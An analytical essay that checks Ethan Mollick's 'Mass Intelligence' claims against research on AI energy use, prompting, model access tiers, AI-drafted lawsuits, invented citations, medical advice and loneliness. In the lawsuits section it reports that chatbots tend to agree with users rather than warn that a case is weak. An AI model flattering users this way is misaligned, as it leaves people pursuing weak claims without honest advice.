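Mollick estimates that a standard prompt uses 0.0003 kWh (0.3 watt-hours) and says that Google's energy efficiency per prompt improved 33-fold in a year. Both claims fit Google's own paper, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which reports that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, down 33-fold from May 2024. The researchers measured power use on Google's working machines and included idle machines and cooling, which many earlier estimates left out. Counting only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

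However, the figure is a median calculated from model averages. Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models behind the app by average energy per prompt, found the model that served the middle prompt, and reported that model's average. Prompts sent to models with higher averages don't affect the result, however much energy they use. To take invented numbers, if 90 prompts used 0.24 watt-hours each and 10 long ones used 10 watt-hours each, the median would still be 0.24, but the mean would be about 1.2, or about five times as high. Elsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a small share of prompts, some with very high token counts, uses a disproportionate amount of energy, but they don't report a mean.

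The 33-fold gain describes a typical Gemini prompt and doesn't apply to a reasoning model working for several minutes. Most of the gain, a factor of 23, came from improvements to the models. One of Google's methods is to serve smaller models that it trained using larger ones as teachers. A company might supply a free tier the same way.

Mollick's footnote on training has a much bigger problem. He cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took a little over 500,000 kWh, which he compares to 18 hours of flight by a Boeing 737. *We did the math on AI's energy footprint* (O'Donnell and Crownhart, 2025), in MIT Technology Review, estimates 50 gigawatt-hours, or 50 million kWh. That is about a hundred times as much, enough for 75 days of flight. OpenAI has not published the actual figure. At Google's 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, 50 gigawatt-hours would cover about 208 billion prompts, or 208 for each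 of a billion users. Spread over that many people, the energy used for training is still modest, but Mollick's number makes it look negligible.

### Does prompting still take skill?

People used to improve a model's answers with tricks. The best known is telling the model to reason step by step, called chain-of-thought prompting. Mollick writes that he and his colleagues found in recent experiments that such techniques "don't really help anymore", and that threatening a model or being nice to it doesn't seem to help on average.

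The experiments come from Wharton's Prompting Science Reports, which are more cautious than Mollick's summary. The first, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), found that small changes in a prompt could produce dramatically different results from the same model. Prompting tricks can still have no effect on average, if a phrase helps on one question and hurts on the next. That leaves users little to learn, but an ordinary user may still get a bad answer because of an unlucky choice of words.

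A later report in the series covered another popular trick, asking a chatbot to act as an expert. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, Meincke said people had expected this to help a lot but "it matters less today".

Whether chain-of-thought prompting helps depends on the model. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that general-purpose models often still benefit from it, while reasoning models set out their steps without being prompted, and the instruction may even interfere. Mollick's claim therefore holds best for reasoning models, which most free users were not using on a typical day in August 2025. Free users were also the least likely to know about chain-of-thought prompting, even though it was most likely to help with the models most of them were using.

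Research on politeness points in several directions:

- Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, wrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and gave them to GPT-4o. It got 80.8% right when the prompts were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude. On 50 questions, that is a difference of two.
- In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons. Many of the differences were small, and Gemini's accuracy barely changed with tone.
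- Kumar (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, scored 22,500 pairs of prompts and responses on eight qualities, including clarity and depth. Polite prompts raised average quality by up to 11%, but the effect varied by language and model.

Mollick's "on average" is reasonably accurate here. Nobody needs to learn a special tone of voice to use a chatbot, though a particular model may respond to one.

Explaining a job to an AI is a different skill from knowing prompting tricks. GPT-5 did worse on professional tasks when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the context from its prompts, and a better model can't supply a client's deadline that nobody has mentioned. Explaining a job is closer to briefing a colleague than to programming, so many people already have some of the skill, but they still have to notice what information the AI is missing.

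### Neil Armstrong in a tuxedo

Mollick illustrates how easy AI is to use with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, an image model that Google code-named "nano banana" and made available to free users. He uploaded a photograph of the Apollo 11 astronauts and one of a sparkly tuxedo, and asked the model to "dress Neil Armstrong on the left in this tuxedo". Seconds later, it produced a picture with realistic folds in the cloth and a NASA pin on the lapel.

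He then asked for Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin in the same outfits on a modern aeroplane. He wanted Armstrong leaning back and playing a trumpet, Aldrin looking nervous and holding a hamburger, and an otter sitting between them using a laptop. The new picture kept Aldrin's ring and Armstrong's pin.

This is a better test than his request for a building creator, because he specified a dozen details and could check whether each one appeared. His instructions were in plain English that anyone could have written. He also notes that an expert would spot flaws and that the results are too random for many professional uses. The tool is easy to use for a joke picture but frustrating for an advertisement that has to be exactly right. He points out that the same ease lets people fabricate historical photographs.

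### What free users get in 2026

By October 2026, according to OpenAI's release notes, ChatGPT gave GPT-6 Luna to Free and Go users and GPT-6 Sol to users on higher plans. The "Pro" reasoning option used GPT-6 Astra. On the three-to-one mix, developers pay 20 times as much per token for Sol as for Luna, and 100 times as much for Astra as for Luna. In November, paying users moved to GPT-6.2 Sol.

MacRumors' *Free ChatGPT Users Get Unlimited Text Chats and GPT-5.6 Luna* reports that OpenAI removed the limit on free users' text chats in August but kept the limits on images and file uploads.

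The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* objected to the same announcement because free users no longer had any access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models, since the "Think" button only makes Luna think for longer. It added that many people don't notice because they assume that "ChatGPT is ChatGPT". OpenAI replied that it was "not accurate" to describe free users as restricted to a weaker experience, because Luna was better than their previous default, GPT-5.5 Instant. The Decoder accepted this but maintained its objection.

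Both were right, because OpenAI compared free users' new model with their old one, and The Decoder compared it with what subscribers got. In OpenAI's internal test on finance, medicine and law, for every 100 answers with at least one factual error from GPT-5.5 Instant, Luna gave 38 and Sol gave 32. That is a large improvement for free users and leaves them fairly close to subscribers. The gap is probably larger on problems that need long reasoning, which this test was not designed to measure. Free users could also get Terra, a model between Luna and Sol, but only in ChatGPT's separate tools for work and programming.

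Whether Mollick was right therefore depends on what "powerful" means. If it means as good as the models he was praising in August 2025, free users had roughly caught up a year later, by OpenAI's own estimate of Luna. If it means close to the best available, it is not enough for free models to improve, because the best models improve too. When progress speeds up, a constant lag of one year becomes a wider gap in ability. In November 2026, someone 13 months behind the frontier would have had an AI that failed at almost every freelance project on the Remote Labor Index, while the best AI succeeded at two in five.

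The comparison with Google also fails here, because free users of ChatGPT get a different model from paying users, while web search gives everyone much the same results.

### Models that money can't buy

Some models are unavailable even to people willing to pay. OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research, to organisations it has approved. Because Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models, Anthropic restricted it in April 2026 to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend.

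That restriction kept similar ability from the public for only two months. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. For people who defend hospitals or banks against hackers, a two-month head start may be worth more than equal access.

A longer delay now looks possible. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did, free models could keep improving every year while only a few thousand of the companies' own employees used the most powerful AI.

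## Risks and strained institutions

Mollick ends "Mass Intelligence" by asking what happens once a billion people have powerful AI. He expects harms and benefits to arrive together. He writes that some people form intense relationships with a chatbot, while others are "being saved from loneliness", and that AI "may be" causing mental breakdowns in some users while helping to diagnose diseases in others. He gives no numbers for any of this, and he hedges the claim about breakdowns but states the one about loneliness as fact.

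Mollick argues more broadly that institutions developed when intelligence was "scarce and expensive", and that AI companies seem as unable to absorb the effects as everyone else. He asks, but does not answer, how to harness a billion people's use of AI while managing the chaos, how to rebuild trust when anyone can fabricate anything, and how to keep what is valuable in human expertise while opening up access to knowledge.

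### What used to be scarce

"Intelligence" is too broad a word to test. Institutions relied on at least three more specific kinds of scarcity:

- Effort. An essay or a lawsuit took hours of work, so it was a rough sign that the writer was able or serious.
- Convincing fakes. Forging a photograph took skill and time, so a court or a newspaper could usually treat a photograph as evidence.
- Expert advice. Doctors and lawyers were expensive. The cost shut out many people who needed help, but those who did get an appointment might also learn that their case was weak.

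AI weakens all three in the same way. It makes text and images very cheap to produce, while checking them still takes someone's time.

A court that can check 100 filings a week keeps up if it receives 100. If AI makes filing easier and the court starts to receive 200, the backlog grows by 100 a week. After a year, 5,200 filings are waiting, and a new one will wait a year for its turn. The court could keep up by spending half as long on each filing, but it would make more mistakes.

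Suppose also that 60 of the original 100 filings had merit, but only 10 of the extra 100 do. If the court picks 100 filings at random each week, it now reaches about 35 good claims instead of 60. People with good claims lose out even though they have done nothing differently. If AI also helped the court check 200 filings a week just as carefully, the court would reach all 70 good claims.

Some institutions can turn work away. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, recall that the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld received five times its usual number of submissions in February 2023 and temporarily closed to new ones. A magazine can also hire more editors, but US federal courts cannot refuse cases wholesale, and only Congress can add judges.

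### More lawsuits

Federal courts are also unusually well documented. Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. People without lawyers accounted for around 11% of cases for about two decades, but their share had reached 16.8% by the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, shows almost the same rise, from 11.33% to 16.94%. According to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, self-represented people filed about 23,000 suits a year between 2005 and 2022, and 41,490 in 2025, an 80% increase.

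The suits also bring more paperwork. By mid-2025, the total number of motions, orders and other docket entries in the first 180 days of these cases was 158% above its pre-AI average, and the cases were not ending any sooner.

Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that nobody has shown that AI caused the rise. Consumer debt and defaults have risen too, and self-represented filings grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, before AI could have been responsible. Shah and Levy don't claim to have identified a causal effect either. But 13% over six years is far less than the recent rise of 80% in about three. The recent growth is also concentrated in areas like consumer credit and civil rights, where the main task is writing a clear account of the facts, and is almost absent from patent and securities cases. AI probably caused a good part of the rise, though it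 is hard to say how much.

Even finding out who used AI is difficult. Shah and Levy's detection software flagged 18% of the complaints they sampled from early 2026, up from 1% in 2023. But Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara County complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their own method on filings they knew involved AI because they cited invented cases. That method found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026.

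### Are the new litigants better off?

Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, wanted to sue four universities that had rejected his son. He approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations but couldn't find an attorney to take the cases, so he and his son used AI to write and file the complaints. Law360 Pulse reports that he has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them.

Most people who sue without a lawyer still lose. Judges dismissed about 60% of their cases before AI and 63% afterwards, while settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%. Fewer than 1% won in either period. Levy therefore thinks it is unclear whether people have gained more access to justice.

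The percentages are similar, but more people may now get settlements because there are many more suits. Twenty per cent of 23,000 is 4,600 settlements a year, and 23% of 41,490 is about 9,500. The second number is only a projection, since many of the 2025 suits are still open, and some settlements may be worth very little. On the same assumptions, dismissals rise from about 13,800 to 26,100, so judges have to deal with far more cases that fail.

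Or Cohen-Sasson, director of the Miami Law & AI Lab, argues that AI has removed two filters on lawsuits. One is the work of drafting a complaint, which he calls the "friction filter". The other is the lawyer who warns a client that the case is weak, which a chatbot is less likely to do because it tends to agree with its user. In his data, judges dismissed 61.1% of complaints that showed signs of AI writing, compared with 53.6% of the rest. That doesn't prove that AI made the complaints worse, because people whom lawyers have turned down may be more likely to use it.

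### Invented citations

The best-known problem with AI in court is the citation of cases it invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of legal decisions about such inventions. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

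The total number of cases keeps growing, but the growth seems to be slowing. Charlotin logged 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the slowdown largely to better AI models and tools, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

Part of the decline may reflect a delay in finding cases. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only 712 when 2025 was nearly over. Charlotin presumably found most of the other 230 or so later, and he will probably find more from recent months. The database also omits any invented citation that no judge noticed.

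Courts have started to adapt. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the Free Law Project's free tools for such checks.

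Anyone can look up whether a case exists, but it takes legal knowledge to judge whether a real case supports the argument, or whether the argument subtly harms the person making it. Most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people without lawyers, who are poorly placed to make those judgments.

### Coursework

A school faces the same difficulty when it uses an essay to judge ability. Even an honest student's essay becomes somewhat weaker evidence, because the teacher can't be sure who wrote it. Hicks reports that some law schools, including Berkeley's, now bar AI for most coursework. Yet in a summer 2026 survey, 96% of summer associates, who are mostly law students working at firms, said they used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier.

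The ban and the survey conflict less than they seem to, because schools want to know what students can do alone, while firms want the work done. But if detectors are as sensitive to their settings as the Santa Clara results suggest, schools can't safely rely on them to enforce a ban when students work at home. They can hold supervised exams instead, but these take staff time and leave less room for long research projects. Schools can still adapt faster than courts because they choose their own assignments.

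None of this shows whether AI helps or hurts learning. A student may hand in a better essay but learn less from writing it, so a fair test would compare students who practised with AI and students who practised without it, on an exam where neither group could use it.

### Photographs

Mollick noted that Google's image model, which had made a picture of Neil Armstrong in a sparkly tuxedo, came with limits on misuse and an invisible watermark. He expected much less restrictive generators to approach its quality "in the coming months".

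The part of his forecast about restrictions soon came true. In early 2026, users got Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised pictures. This doesn't show whether Grok matched Google's model in quality, but even lower-quality pictures can humiliate people.

Less restricted generators also limit what watermarks can do. A watermark can show that a picture came from Google's model, but a picture without one might be a photograph or come from a generator that doesn't add one. Anyone who needs to rely on a picture then has to find out who took it and whether other evidence supports it. A reader of Mollick's essay pointed out that people could verify events objectively for only a short period of history, and that before then they had to ask someone they trusted. Courts and newspapers can still do that, but it takes longer than looking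 at a photograph.

A photograph by itself now proves less. This also helps dishonest people who appear in genuine photographs, because they can more easily claim that the pictures are fake. But "Anyone can fabricate anything" is too strong if it means that nobody can tell what happened.

### Medical advice

Cheap advice helps only if people can use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read about a patient with symptoms such as a sudden, severe headache, then listed possible conditions and chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

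When the researchers gave the full scenario directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, and most people chose wrongly.

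Information was lost at two points in the conversations. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, often because the user had left something out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message included only part of the necessary information. Second, when a model did mention a relevant condition, many users left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

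The mistakes could be dangerous. Two users described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

These results count against Mollick's claim that AI is now easy enough to use without a manual. They count less against his remark about diagnosis, because some patients can benefit even if the average user does not. One important limit of the trial is that its participants were acting out a script, and real patients can notice symptoms that a script omits. Another is that the models were older than GPT-5, and a newer one might ask better questions before it answers. Bean and colleagues still recommend that developers test this with real people, because tests with medical exam questions and simulated patients did not predict how badly their participants would do.

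Doctors have some of the same trouble. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with AI did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without it, and both did worse than the AI alone. A hospital that simply gives its staff a chatbot may gain much less than you would expect from the chatbot's test scores.

### People in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives them as shares of the people active in a given week. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, so tiny shares become very large numbers:

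| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number out of 800 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The numbers are also uncertain. OpenAI tolerates some false alarms to catch more real cases. If its software wrongly flagged just one user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, and OpenAI didn't correct for this, 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. The software could also miss people in real trouble.

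Even perfect counts wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused these crises, because any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it. To find out whether ChatGPT makes crises more common, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or follow people from before they started using it. OpenAI's figures do show that one company's consumer product now handles a very large number of conversations every week in which a bad answer could do serious harm.

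OpenAI's work on GPT-5 gives some reason to doubt Mollick's suspicion that the company is "unable to absorb" this. Besides sending some distressed users to a different model, it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and retrained GPT-5. In difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, experts found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. On a separate automated test, the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91%. A company can give such an improvement to all its users at once, which a health service cannot do by training its doctors better.

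OpenAI chose unusually hard conversations for the test, so the remaining 9% can't be applied to 1.2 million people. But OpenAI wrote the standards and ran the test itself, and the experts agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time about whether an answer was acceptable. Mollick was too pessimistic if he meant that companies can't reduce these harms, but OpenAI's own tests can't establish whether companies have reduced them enough.

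### Loneliness

Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend were lonelier than the rest. AI companions may make people lonely, lonely people may look for AI companions, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may lead to both. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell from their findings which explanation is right.

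A randomised trial can test whether a chatbot reduces loneliness, because chance decides who gets the chatbot. Li's *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* studied 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, they either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with the AI reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did.

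Another trial had a similar result. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, with 183 people, in which the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships and was less habit-forming than the word games.

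The evidence that people are "being saved from loneliness" is weak, at least over a few weeks. Li notes that brief chats bring immediate benefits, and someone who feels better for an evening may reasonably call that help. The trials are also poor evidence that companions make typical users lonelier, since the chatbot groups did about as well as people who wrote in a journal or played word games.

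Longer use could have different effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for about a year. It links sustained companionship with less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey, though the researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts. They also did not randomly assign people to use a companion, so the users who became most attached may have differed from the others in ways the surveys did not capture.

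The trials also provide little evidence about the intense relationships that worried Mollick. If heightened attachment affects 0.15% of users, or about one in 670, most trials with 100 students would include no such users. Researchers would need many thousands of participants, or access to the companies' own records, to learn how companions affect them.
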